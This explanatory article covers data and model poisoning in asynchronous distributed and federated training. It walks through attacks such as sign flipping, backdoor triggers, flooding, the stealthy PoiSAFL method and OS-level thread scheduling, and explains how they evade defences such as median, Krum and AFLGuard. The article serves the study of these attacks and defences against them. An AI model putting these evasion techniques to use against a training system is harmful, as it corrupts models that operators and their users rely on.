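# Poisoning through stale updates in asynchronous distributed training

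## How does asynchronous training work, and why do updates arrive stale?

Asynchronous distributed training uses many computers at once to train one machine-learning model. A central server holds the model and updates it as soon as any computer sends in a result, without waiting for the others. This suits machines of very unequal speed, such as a large group of phones. But while a slow machine is computing, the server keeps updating the model with results from faster ones. The slow machine's result is therefore stale when it arrives, because it was computed from a version the server has already replaced. Staleness makes it harder to catch poisoning, the deliberate sending of bad results to damage the model, because an honest result that is old enough can look as wrong as a malicious one.

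### Gradient descent with a server and workers

A model can be treated as a long list of numbers x. Training searches for values of x that give a small loss f(x), which measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. Computing the gradient over all the data takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random sample. The update is x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg, where g is the estimate and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

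To split the work, the server sends copies of the model to workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back as an update. In federated learning, the workers are devices that keep their data local, and they are usually called "clients".

The simplest schedule is synchronous: the server sends x_t to every worker, waits for all the gradients, averages them and takes one step. In asynchronous training it takes a step on every arrival and hands the newest model to the worker that has just reported. The rule becomes

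x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg, where the worker computed g on x_{t−τ}.

The staleness, or delay, τ is the number of times the model has changed since the version on which the worker computed g. *Taming Momentum in a Distributed Asynchronous Environment* (2019) instead counts the updates that the server received from other workers in the meantime. The two counts are the same if the server applies every update it receives, but differ once it stores or discards updates.

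### Three workers, nine seconds

Suppose workers A, B and C need 2, 5 and 9 seconds to compute one gradient, and messages take no time. Under the synchronous schedule, all three start from x_0. A idles for 7 seconds after finishing, and B idles for 4. The server takes its first step at second 9, with τ = 0 for every gradient. An asynchronous server takes six steps in the same 9 seconds.

In this example, the loss is f(x) = x²/2, which has its minimum at 0 and whose gradient at x is x. Training starts at x_0 = 4 with η = 0.5 and no sampling noise, so every gradient is exact for the version the worker started from.

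| Second | Worker | Version used | Model on arrival | τ | Gradient sent | Model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | x_0 = 4 | x_0 = 4 | 0 | 4 | x_1 = 2 |
| 4 | A | x_1 = 2 | x_1 = 2 | 0 | 2 | x_2 = 1 |
| 5 | B | x_0 = 4 | x_2 = 1 | 2 | 4 | x_3 = −1 |
| 6 | A | x_2 = 1 | x_3 = −1 | 1 | 1 | x_4 = −1.5 |
| 8 | A | x_4 = −1.5 | x_4 = −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | x_5 = −0.75 |
| 9 | C | x_0 = 4 | x_5 = −0.75 | 5 | 4 | x_6 = −2.75 |

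B's gradient of 4 was correct at x_0, but by second 5 the model has come down to 1, so the step carries it past the minimum to −1. A second later, A's gradient, which was computed on the other side of the minimum, pushes the model further out. C's update does the most damage, taking the model from −0.75 to −2.75 and raising the loss from 0.28 to 3.78. Every worker has been honest, and six fresh gradients would have brought the model to 0.06.

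With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the same six arrivals bring the model from 4 down to 1.86 without crossing the minimum, and every stale gradient moves the model closer to it. A stale gradient does harm when the model has moved far since the gradient was computed, and that distance depends on η as well as on τ.

Over a long run in which all n workers keep reporting, the average τ is close to n − 1, however fast or slow the workers are. Each time the server updates the model, the gradients that the other n − 1 workers are still computing become one step staler. Each update therefore adds n − 1 to the total staleness and uses up one gradient, which makes the average about n − 1 per gradient. The workers' speeds only affect how the staleness is distributed among them. *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* (2021) cites measurements from a run with 40 workers in which the average delay was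 40, close to the predicted 39, and the largest was 1,200.

### Why operators accept stale updates, and what they pay

Asynchronous training is attractive because slow workers, or stragglers, no longer hold up the rest. Stragglers occur even among identical machines, because chips overheat, networks falter, and one bad component can delay a whole cluster (Maranjyan, 2025, *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*). Synchronous training also makes a cluster of identical machines hard to upgrade piecemeal, since a new, faster processor has to wait for the old ones. When the workers are phones, which drop out without notice, the wait for the last one may never end.

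*Bridging the Gap Between Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Asynchronous Optimization Is Surprisingly Difficult* (Tyurin, 2026) collects bounds on training time from earlier work. If worker i needs c_i seconds per gradient, synchronous SGD needs time proportional to the largest c_i, and asynchronous SGD needs time proportional to their harmonic mean, n / (1/c_1 + … + 1/c_n), with the same remaining factor in both. For A, B and C, these values are 9 and 3.7. These are upper bounds that hide constants, and they assume that all workers draw on the same data. When each worker has different data, a slow worker may hold examples that nobody else has, so the best achievable time again depends on the largest c_i. Tyurin proves that requiring the workers' gradients to be very similar does not close the gap with the shared-data case, at least when the target accuracy is high. The provable gain from asynchronous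 training is therefore smallest in federated learning, where workers hold different data, even though the practical case for not waiting is strongest there.

Asynchrony is not the only way to keep fast machines busy. Maranjyan describes Rennala SGD, in which the server holds one model fixed, collects gradients as they arrive until it has enough, and then updates the model. It discards late gradients, so it never applies stale ones, and it still reaches the best possible time when the data are identical across machines. Maranjyan's own asynchronous method matches that time by discarding updates above a staleness threshold. Most training of very large models remains synchronous.

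Even without an attacker, stale updates make training take more batches to achieve the same progress. *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by simulating random delays on a single machine, which kept hardware differences from affecting the result. Image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and the study counted the batches needed to reach 71% test accuracy. Staleness raised that number by up to sixfold, and it slowed deeper networks more than shallow ones. At a maximum delay of 16, plain SGD needed less than twice as many batches as it did without delays. Adam and RMSProp, two popular variants that adapt the step size, slowed down much more, and RMSProp sometimes never reached 71%.

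Dai and colleagues also offer an explanation based on a quantity they call gradient coherence. It is the smallest inner product between the current gradient and any gradient from the last s steps, divided by the squared length of the current gradient. If it is positive, a small step against any of those recent gradients still leads downhill. In the example above, at x_5, it is 4 × (−0.75) / 0.75², or about −5.3. On real networks, they found that coherence was positive through most of training, with exceptions early on at the highest staleness. The toy example is therefore harsher than an ordinary run, though coherence was lower in deeper networks than in shallow ones.

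Semi-asynchronous training is a compromise between the two schedules, in which the server waits for a batch of updates but lets them differ in age. If the server in the example waited for three updates before each step, it would step at seconds 5 and 9, and the second batch would contain updates with τ of 1, 0 and 1. *Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race* (2018) treats such variants as points on a trade-off between error and running time. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines synchronous training as using batches without delay, semi-asynchronous training as using batches with delay, and asynchronous training as using single updates with delay. Papers can apply these labels differently. *SecureAFL* classifies the method of *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) as asynchronous, but that paper describes its method as fully asynchronous for the workers,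 who get a new model at once, and semi-asynchronous for the server, which waits until none of its buffers is empty.

### What a malicious worker can do

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, after the Byzantine Generals Problem, in which commanders must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The cause may be malice or a temporary malfunction (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*). A Byzantine worker may send anything at any time and may collude with others. The server stays honest. The running example from here on has n = 10 workers, of which f = 2 are malicious. By the count above, a typical update in this system is about nine versions old.

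The attacker's aim takes one of two forms. Untargeted poisoning makes the model bad at everything. Targeted poisoning makes it give an answer of the attacker's choice on certain inputs and leaves the rest of its behaviour alone, which makes the damage harder to notice. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, describe most of the attacks that recur in tests of defences:

- Label flipping: the worker trains on falsified labels, replacing class y with class C − 1 − y, where C is the number of classes.
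- Gaussian noise: the worker sends random numbers with mean zero and a large spread.
- Backdoor: the worker copies some of its training examples, stamps a trigger on them (a small patch in the corner of an image, say), relabels them as the class it wants, trains on the mixture and scales up the resulting update. The finished model then gives the chosen label to any input that carries the patch.

Sign flipping, which Gao and colleagues list among the untargeted attacks, is even simpler. The worker computes an honest gradient and sends its negative. At second 9 of the example, the true gradient was −0.75, so a sign-flipper would have sent 0.75. The honest worker C sent 4, which also had the wrong sign and was further from the true gradient.

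Attackers also differ in what they know. Fang and colleagues define a partial-knowledge attacker as one that sees only the data and updates of the workers it controls. A full-knowledge attacker sees every worker's data and updates, along with the server's method and its settings. Gao and colleagues assume that even a partial-knowledge attacker knows which defence is in place. Both groups test against full knowledge, because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand one that knows less.

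None of the speed results above account for a malicious worker. Maranjyan explicitly assumes that delays are non-adversarial, meaning that they come from hardware and networks rather than from anyone's intent. A malicious worker chooses when to send its updates as well as what they contain, so it can hide among late updates or flood the server with frequent ones.

### Why the standard defences need a batch

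Averaging workers' updates does not protect the model from a malicious worker. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single Byzantine worker can force any weighted sum of updates to equal any vector U. With ten workers and a plain average, it sends 10U minus the sum of the other nine updates. Against an asynchronous server, it doesn't need to know the other updates. It can move the model from x_t to a point y by sending (x_t − y)/η, where η is the learning rate.

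Krum uses only one update and ignores the rest. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of malicious ones, then picks the update with the lowest score. With ten workers, two of them malicious, an update needs six close neighbours to score well, and the two attackers can supply only one for each other. The guarantee requires that 2f + 2 < n, which holds here (6 < 10), and that the noise in honest gradients is small compared with the true gradient.

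*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value separately for each number in the list. If two of ten values are extreme and the other eight are honest, the median still lies between the third and sixth smallest honest values. The trimmed mean, a closely related method, drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.

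Both rules depend on comparing updates, but a fully asynchronous server receives them one at a time, so it has nothing to compare each one with. For example, the median of a single value is that value, regardless of who sent it.

Storing each worker's latest update does not by itself fix this, because the proofs also need honest updates to agree. Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest gradients scatter around the true gradient at the same x_t, and Yin and colleagues have the server send one model to every machine before it aggregates. If the server aggregated the latest update from each worker at second 9, when it holds x_5 = −0.75, it would have −1.5 from A and 4 from each of B and C. The median is 4, and Krum also returns 4 because B's and C's updates are identical. Both rules reject A's gradient, the only one with the right sign, even though no attacker is present. At η = 0.1,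 the model would be at 2.3 and the three updates would be 2.5, 4 and 4, so the median would be wrong only in size. Whether robust aggregation works with stale updates thus depends on how far the model moves between the oldest update in the batch and the newest.

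## How can an attacker use delay?

An attacker can exploit delay in four ways. It can hide a false update among honest ones that are wrong because they are old. It can send the server so many updates that most of those received are its own. It can choose when an update arrives. An attacker who controls the machines or the network, but none of the workers, can also delay an honest update long enough for it to do damage when it arrives. Only the first method requires a forged update, meaning one that the worker did not get by computing a gradient as instructed.

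| Method | Does it need forged updates? | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Yes | What its workers send |
| Flooding | No, but forging adds to the damage | How often its workers report |
| Choosing the moment | No | When its workers report and which model version they use |
| Delaying honest workers | No | Scheduling or the network |

### Hiding: how wrong can an honest update be?

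An honest update is wrong only by the amount the gradient has changed since the worker received its copy of the model. The Lipschitz constant L limits that change. Any two versions x and y of the model satisfy ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖, where ∇f is the true gradient and the double bars stand for length.

Suppose an honest worker sends the exact gradient at x_{t−τ}, while the server now holds x_t. In between, the server has changed the model τ times, each time moving it by η times the length of an update. If no update was longer than G, the whole movement is at most ητG, and so

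‖∇f(x_t) − ∇f(x_{t−τ})‖ ≤ L‖x_t − x_{t−τ}‖ ≤ LητG.

With L = 1, η = 0.1 and G = 1, the limit is 1 at τ = 10 and 2 at τ = 20. A gradient of length 1 is also at distance 2 from its exact reverse. So at τ = 20, a sign-flipped update may be no further from the true gradient than an honest update could be, and a server that checks only distance cannot identify it as malicious.

The limit LητG is a worst case, reached only if all τ steps point the same way. In the three-worker run with η = 0.5 and L = 1, C's gradient was off by 4.75, exactly the distance the model had moved, while LητG would have allowed an error of 10. A server that stores old versions can measure this distance and multiply it by L to get a tighter limit. It still has to estimate L, which nobody knows for a large neural network, and the current gradient, which it does not have. A filter has to allow for errors in these estimates,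 sampling noise in honest updates, and differences between even fresh gradients when workers hold different data.

The limit has another weakness because G covers every update the server has applied, including malicious ones. One very long malicious update moves the model far at once, so every honest update in progress at that time looks worse when it arrives. No fixed limit exists unless the server caps the length of updates.

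Hiding alone does modest damage when all workers report equally often. If eight of ten workers send the correct gradient and two send its reverse, the model takes eight steps forward for every two back. Training still moves in the right direction, but at 60% of its normal speed.

### Flooding: a few workers, most of the updates

An asynchronous server updates the model whenever a worker's gradient arrives, so a worker's influence depends on its share of the updates. If f of n workers are malicious and report r times as often as the others, they send fr / (fr + n − f) of the updates. With two malicious workers out of ten and r = 10, that is 20 of every 28 updates, or 71%. Their share exceeds half once r is greater than 4. If they flip the sign of their gradients when r = 10, the server takes 20 steps in the wrong direction for every eight in the right one, and the loss rises.

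*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a flooding attack. An honest machine can report only as fast as it can compute, but a malicious one can skip the computation and send any vector. The server's log shows the high rate but not the reason for it. In the three-worker example, A was honest and sent four of the six updates because it was fast.

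The attacker can also flood training with correct gradients. Suppose the eight honest workers hold data for which the best model is x = 0, the two attackers hold data for which it is x = 1, and every loss is a quadratic like the one in the earlier example. If all workers send updates at the same rate and the learning rate is small, training settles near 0.2. If the attackers send updates ten times as often, it settles near 0.71, even though every update is a true gradient on the sender's own data. Extra correct gradients don't cause this harm if all workers draw on the same data.

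Flooding also makes the honest workers' updates staler. In the ten-worker system, 27 other updates arrive while an honest worker computes a gradient, up from nine, so the gradient's staleness rises from 9 to 27. A flooding worker's update is only about 1.8 versions old. The average staleness across all updates is still 9, as the counting argument in the previous section shows, but most of the staleness now falls on the honest workers. With the same L, η and G as before, the possible error of an honest update triples from 0.9 to 2.7.

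This makes a simple limit on staleness dangerous. A server that discarded every update more than 15 versions old would reject the updates from all eight honest workers and keep only the attackers'. Honest updates would continue to exceed the limit, because the attackers alone would still change the model 20 times between one honest report and the next.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that a flooding client can make delays arbitrarily large, and that earlier guarantees for asynchronous training avoid this problem by assuming either a known maximum delay for most clients or a limit on the proportion of malicious updates. A guarantee that tolerates up to 40% malicious updates does not cover the system above, even though only 20% of its workers are malicious. Their method, Throttle, shrinks the weight of each repeated update from the same client, so sending more updates soon stops helping the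 attacker.

Collecting updates in a batch does not remove the problem by itself. If the server takes the first ten updates to arrive, about seven will come from the two attackers, who can then control the median. Keeping only the newest update from each worker counts each worker once, but the updates from the eight honest workers may still be very old.

An attacker who controls only slow machines can be at a disadvantage under asynchronous training. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving the attacker the slowest 20% of 60 clients. Label flipping and sign flipping did less damage under asynchronous training than under semi-asynchronous training, in which slow clients got more chances to take part. Part of the gap arises because the comparison held the number of model changes equal. An asynchronous server uses only one update per change, and few of those updates come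 from the slowest clients.

### PoiSAFL: hiding and reporting every round

PoiSAFL is an attack that combines hiding with frequent reporting. Pang and colleagues designed it to lower a model's accuracy while the server's defences are running. They knew of no earlier poisoning attack or defence made specifically for semi-asynchronous training. Gao and colleagues mistakenly list PoiSAFL among the defences for this kind of training.

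The limit derived above means that a server that accepts stale clients must tolerate the most outdated honest one, so the attacker keeps its own contributions no more suspicious than that client's. Clients in this system send whole models rather than gradients. The attacker cannot see the honest clients' models, but it controls at least one fast client and keeps that client's past models. If the stalest client is S rounds behind, the attacker uses its own model from S rounds ago as a stand-in for the stalest client's model.

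Each malicious model must then have a loss at most 2.5 times that of the old model and be at most 0.8 times as far from the current global model as the old model is. Pang and colleagues chose 2.5 after trying values from 1 to 8, because smaller values left the malicious model too weak to do much damage and larger ones made it easy to detect.

To build such a model, the attacker first trains a "seed" model to give wrong answers. The attacker then trains a model for each malicious client, partly to imitate the seed and partly to give correct answers, until the loss is low enough. Finally, it scales each model to bring the distance within the limit. Because these models are trained on real data, their predictions also look confident, which helps them pass defences that reject uncertain models.

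The attacker knows its own clients' data and can observe how often every client takes part, but it does not know the honest clients' data or which defence the server uses. It has enough computing power to produce its models faster than the fastest honest client can train, so all the malicious clients report in every round, with a staleness of 1. A server that gives less weight to stale models therefore gives the malicious models full weight.

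Pang and colleagues tested the attack with 60 clients, 20% of them malicious. Honest clients took between 1 and 6 units of time to train, and after every unit the server combined the updates that had arrived. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, the attack began at round 100 of 150. The table shows the accuracy lost in percentage points, averaged over three runs, with the data spread evenly across clients. Without an attack, accuracy was 89% to 90% in every row.

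| Defence | Worst of six rival attacks | PoiSAFL | PoiSAFL, type of defence known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.1 | 58.8 | 79.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.8 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| AFLGuard, which compares updates with a trusted reference | 0.2 | 17.6 | 38.4 |
| LFR, which judges models by loss or accuracy | 0.6 | 47.8 | 79.5 |
| Efilter, which rejects uncertain models | 4.9 | 48.4 | 79.6 |

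A loss of 79 points leaves about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing at random among ten classes. An attacker that knows the type of defence does more damage because it can drop the constraints that the defence does not check. AFLGuard was the most robust defence in the table, but it needs trusted data on the server.

PoiSAFL did not always clearly outperform rival attacks. On German traffic sign data spread unevenly across clients, it lowered accuracy under AFLGuard by 8.2 points, and an older attack lowered it by 8.1. Against FLARE, a defence that compares clients' models near the last layer of the network, PoiSAFL lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21.6 points, while plain label flipping lowered it by 44.6.

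The comparison with rival attacks also mixes two causes, because PoiSAFL's malicious clients report every round while the rivals' reported at whatever speed their machines had. Pang and colleagues give these slower reports as one reason for the rivals' weak results. If the training times put ten clients at each of the six speeds, the average client reports 0.41 times per round, so the 48 honest clients send about 20 models per round. PoiSAFL's 12 clients send 12, or roughly 38% of the total, while 12 clients at ordinary speeds would send about 20%. A rule that discards the most deviant fifth of the models could in principle remove all of the rivals' models but only about half of PoiSAFL's.

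Other tests in the paper show that the damage did not depend on reporting frequency alone. When Pang and colleagues left out the step that keeps the loss low, the malicious clients still reported every round, but the damage under LFR, Efilter and a third defence, Sageflow, became negligible. Without the scaling step, the attack did little damage against AFLGuard. Hiding the malicious updates was therefore necessary against these defences. No test changed the reporting rate alone, so it is unknown whether hiding would have been enough at an ordinary rate.

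The same doubt applies to the result most directly about delay. Pang and colleagues set the maximum staleness to 3, 6 and 9, and the damage grew as it rose. This fits the hiding argument, since an older reference model allows more deviation. But if they raised the maximum by making honest clients slower, those clients also reported less often. Under the same assumption about speeds, the malicious share of reports would rise from about 29% to 38% and then 44%. The trend could come from better hiding, a larger malicious share or both.

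As a possible defence, Pang and colleagues suggest admitting only a random selection of models at each level of staleness. This would limit how many malicious models enter a round, because those models all have the same staleness. They warn that it could lower accuracy considerably when there is no attack.

### Choosing when to report

A worker can do damage by delivering a correct gradient late. In the three-worker example, A and C both computed the same gradient on x_0. A's arrived at second 2 and moved the model halfway to the minimum, while C's arrived at second 9 and did more harm than any other update in the run. A malicious worker that finished at second 2 could cause the same harm by waiting until second 9 to send its gradient. Even if the server recomputed the gradient on x_0, it would find no error.

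The server can measure delay because it knows which version it last sent to each worker and how many times the model has changed since. Otsuka and colleagues define delay in this way, as the number of steps since the client's previous report, so the server can calculate it entirely from its own records. If a system instead relies on the versions that workers report, an attacker can claim its update is fresh when the server gives stale updates less weight, or claim it is stale when a filter is more lenient with older ones.

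The server cannot tell, even from a perfect log, what a worker did with the model it received. The worker may have computed its update on an older copy it had kept, or on a newer one passed to it by a colluding worker. It may also have finished long ago and deliberately waited, which looks the same in the log as a slow phone. To check any of this, the server would have to repeat the computation on the worker's data, which federated learning keeps on the device.

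An attacker has more reason to wait if the server scales its tolerance with staleness, as the limit LητG would suggest. PoiSAFL's clients, at a staleness of 1, would then get one-sixth of the tolerance given to a client at 6, so an attacker could hold its models back to qualify for more. A worker that waits reports less often, however, and many servers also give late updates less weight. An attacker with two workers can still report often by having one wait while the other floods the server with updates.

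A malicious client can also refuse to report. Throttle divides training into rounds and restores every client's full weight only when all clients have reported at least once. As Otsuka and colleagues describe the algorithm, one silent client would keep a round open indefinitely, and the honest clients' repeated updates would count for less and less until training nearly stopped. An operator could prevent this by removing clients that stay silent too long, but might also remove honest clients that are slow.

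### Delaying honest work

Some attackers control no worker but do control the operating system of a rented machine, which decides which parts of a program run and when. Researchers have asked what such an attacker could do to asynchronous training through scheduling alone.

*The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (2018) models the attacker as a scheduler who tries to slow training and knows the algorithm and all of its random choices. Training runs on a single machine, where many threads (separate strands of one program) read and change the same copy of the model. Each thread acts as a worker, and there is no server. Under parameter settings the paper calls reasonable, the slowdown is at most about √(τ_max n), where n is the number of threads and τ_max measures how many operations can overlap with a single one. This limits the slowdown only if τ_max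 is finite. For ten threads and τ_max = 1,000, the bound is about 100. Almost all earlier bounds grew in proportion to τ_max.

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed that a scheduler can also ruin the finished model. In its scenario, a customer sends a model and training data to a cloud provider it does not trust. The customer protects both by running the training inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields even from the operating system. The provider cannot alter the data, code or gradients, but it can still pause and resume threads because the enclave does not cover scheduling.

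The attack has three versions. The simplest relies on the common practice of lowering the learning rate during training. In the tests, the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001. If the operating system pauses a thread early and resumes it near the end, the thread still uses its old rate and takes steps 100 times larger than intended. The learning rate is stale, though the gradient may be fresh.

The second version pushes the model towards a label the attacker chooses. Each thread trains on small random batches, and by chance some batches contain too many examples of one class. The operating system can often identify these batches from the memory a thread reads, without seeing the images. It pauses a thread that holds a suitable batch and later lets the thread apply the update from that batch at the old, high learning rate.

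The third version uses stale gradients and works even when every thread has the final learning rate. The researchers found that even large numbers of stale updates made no noticeable difference to a model that had finished learning. They attribute this to gradients near a minimum, which point in unpredictable directions and largely cancel out. The attacker therefore has many threads compute updates from the same version of the model, using batches skewed towards the same class so that the updates point in similar directions, and then releases the updates together.

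Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attacks on a network trained on CIFAR-10 to more than 90% accuracy. With the old learning rate, each malicious step lowered accuracy further, and ruining the model usually took several steps. An unattacked model chose each of the ten labels about 10% of the time. In the targeted attack, two threads with batches of 64 images, 30% of them from the target class, raised that to between 26% and 37% for the three labels reported. Four threads with batches of 128, 20% from the target class, raised it to only 11% to 17%. Larger batches gave the attacker less skew to exploit, because random sampling rarely skews a large batch by much.

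The version with stale gradients needed far more threads. For batches with a skew of 20% or 30%, the tests used 100 to 1,000 attack threads. Single-class batches needed only a few dozen, but such batches almost never occur by chance.

No experiment ran the whole attack. At the time, no complete asynchronous training system for enclaves was publicly available. The researchers confirmed on real protected hardware that an operating system could recognise skewed batches and pause the right threads, but the small program they used did not train a network. They measured accuracy separately in ordinary PyTorch training code, where they loaded a finished model and applied the malicious updates directly. The tests therefore show what the updates do to a model and that an operating system can control the threads as the attack requires, but not how often the two steps would work together in practice.

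In all three versions, the operating system has to release the threads it has delayed just before training stops. If honest training continues after the malicious step, the loss jumps but usually falls back.

Many systems avoid, by design, the two versions of the attack that exploit the learning rate. In the server arrangement described in the previous section, the server multiplies each gradient by its own current η, so a paused worker cannot bring back an old rate. Chiron, an enclave-based training system, left the learning rate with the workers and so remained exposed. For systems like it, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend making all threads wait for one another periodically, for example after each pass through the data. Neither measure stops the version that uses stale gradients. Defences against Byzantine workers are not a complete solution either, because they assume that most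 workers behave properly, and an operating system can interfere with all of them.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues called for a formal study of what such an attacker can do. Five and six years later, PoiSAFL and Throttle both returned to studying attackers who are among the workers.

Outsiders may be able to learn which clients to delay. Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, listened to the radio traffic of three clients training over a 5G network. The clients encrypted their updates, but the base station announces without encryption which device may transmit, when and how much. The researchers used these announcements to follow each device's cycle of receiving a model, computing and uploading, and from this they identified the type of neural network with an average score of 0.93 out of 1. Their clients trained synchronously, and the researchers only listened, without interfering. In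 an asynchronous system, an attacker with the same knowledge would be able to tell when a particular client was about to report. Interfering at that moment would make an honest update stale or, where the server enforces a staleness limit, cause the server to discard it.

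## What is impossible when delays have no limit?

One malicious worker can stop training from succeeding if honest workers may be arbitrarily late and the server accepts any number of updates in a row from the same worker. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) proved this for "any distributed SGD scheme" in Theorem 2 of *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, which introduced Kardam, a defence for asynchronous servers. Under these conditions, no scheme can be Byzantine-resilient for any f ≥ 1. A scheme is Byzantine-resilient if the true gradient at x_t converges to zero with probability 1, whatever up to f Byzantine workers send.

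### One fast worker is enough

The proof uses a schedule in which the server receives updates only from the attacker. This schedule is possible because, when delays have no limit, every honest worker can be slower than the attacker by any factor. The server doesn't limit successive updates from one worker, so it accepts them all, and the attacker decides every step.

Take the loss x²/2 again, with x_0 = 4 and η = 0.1. The attacker can move the model to 100 by sending −960 and keep it there by sending zeros. A cap on the length of updates only slows this down. With a cap of 1, the model moves 0.1 per step and reaches 100 after 960 steps. The number of honest workers makes no difference, because none of them has reported yet.

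The proof leaves open whether the honest updates come late or never come. If they never came, the theorem would also rule out servers that limit successive updates, as Kardam does. Such a server would accept a few updates from the attacker and then wait forever at a point where the gradient is not zero. Limiting successive updates can only help if every honest update arrives eventually, after a finite wait of any length, which is how distributed computing usually defines asynchrony.

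The attack on an unprotected server still works under this reading. Suppose an honest update computed on x_0 arrives when the model is at 100 and moves it to 99.6. The attacker replies with −4, which moves the model back to 100. The attacker can send as many updates as it needs before the next honest one arrives.

If only one of the two quantities is limited, the theorem no longer applies, but training is not necessarily safe. In the flooding example of the previous section, honest updates were never more than about 27 versions old, yet the two attackers still drove the loss up. A limit on delay helps if the server uses it, for example by waiting long enough that every functioning worker must have reported.

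### Servers that can judge an update

The proof infers that if a server accepts any number of updates, it will accept any update. But a server could accept an unlimited number of updates from one worker and still check each of them. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) does this by estimating whether an update would reduce the loss on data that the server holds. It sets no limit on the workers' delays or on the number of attackers, and it does not need to know who sent an update, yet Xie and colleagues prove that training converges. This contradicts the theorem if "any" scheme is taken literally.

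It does not contradict the argument behind the theorem, which tacitly assumes that the server's only information about the loss comes from workers. In one case, the true loss is (x − 1)²/2, and a fast, honest worker sends its gradients. In another, the true loss is x²/2, and a fast, malicious worker sends the gradients of (x − 1)²/2. Until another worker reports, the server receives identical messages in both cases, so it must respond identically. If it follows the worker to x = 1, it reaches the minimum in the first case but not in the second, where the minimum is at x = 0. A server with a sample of real data can tell the cases apart by comparing the loss at 0 with the loss at 1.

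Zeno++ also requires the server's data to resemble the workers' data, and the gradient the server uses for checking to be no more than a fixed number of versions old. Its convergence result is in terms of the number of accepted updates rather than time. If honest workers send nothing and the server rejects everything the attackers send, the model does not change, and there is no limit on how long this can last.

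Otsuka and colleagues' method, Throttle, avoids the theorem in a different way. It has no data of its own, and it accepts unlimited successive updates with no bound on delay or on the malicious share. But each repeated update from a client counts for less, by a factor q, so a client's total weight in one round cannot exceed 1/n + 1/(q − 1). With ten clients and q = 11, this limit is 0.2, twice the weight of a client that reports once.

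The guarantee for Throttle is correspondingly weaker than Byzantine resilience. It allows an error that grows with G²f²/(q − 1)², where G is again the greatest length of an honest gradient. More training does not remove this error, even if gradients contain no sampling noise. Raising q shrinks it but also reduces what fast honest clients contribute, until training is effectively synchronous. Otsuka and colleagues also assume that all clients draw on the same data. Their result is consistent with Theorem 2 and shows that a server can limit a client's influence without limiting how many updates that client sends.

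### The appeal to consensus theory

Damaskinos and colleagues add that a result about consensus provides another proof. In consensus, several machines each start with a value, such as 0 or 1, and must all settle on one of those values. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this if messages may take any finite time and even one machine may crash. A machine that has heard nothing from another cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is slow. It could wait forever for a crashed machine, or go ahead without a message that would have led to the opposite decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that some order of deliveries can always keep the machines undecided.

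Damaskinos and colleagues claim that an asynchronous SGD scheme that tolerated Byzantine workers without limiting successive updates could be used to build asynchronous Byzantine consensus, which is impossible. They state this in one sentence of the main text and do not construct the consensus protocol there.

It is not obvious how to construct one. The 1985 result rules out only deterministic protocols, and randomised protocols can reach consensus with probability 1. SGD is itself random, and the definition of Byzantine resilience requires only convergence with probability 1. The honest server is a further difficulty, because the machines in the 1985 result have no coordinator that never fails. If they had one, they could reach consensus by sending it their values and letting it announce a choice. Damaskinos and colleagues note that an operator can make the server reliable by replicating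 it, but the standard way to keep replicas identical already uses consensus.

In *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, some of the same researchers later called Byzantine SGD "easier than consensus", even when no server is trustworthy (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019). If it is easier, solving it would not automatically solve consensus. This statement and the 2018 claim can both be true, because the 2019 method, ByzSGD, uses at most one gradient per worker in each step, while the 2018 claim concerns schemes without such a limit. But the reduction is still only asserted, so the argument for Theorem 2 depends on the fast attacker.

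### Why the limit is one third

Suppose the server uses at most one update per worker in each step and waits for several before it changes the model. Malicious workers may send nothing, so the server cannot wait for all n updates and can count on only n − f. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) similarly notes that if honest machines in a network without a server wait for all their neighbours, malicious neighbours can stop them by withholding messages.

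Some of those n − f updates may be malicious. If the f workers that have not reported are all honest but slow, then f of the updates received are malicious and n − 2f are honest. The honest updates form a majority only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f. With ten workers and two attackers, the server waits for eight updates, and at least six of them are honest. With four attackers, it can wait for only six updates, and four of them may be malicious.

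If honest workers always report within a known time, any worker still silent after that must be faulty, and the server can proceed without losing any honest update. It then needs only n > 2f.

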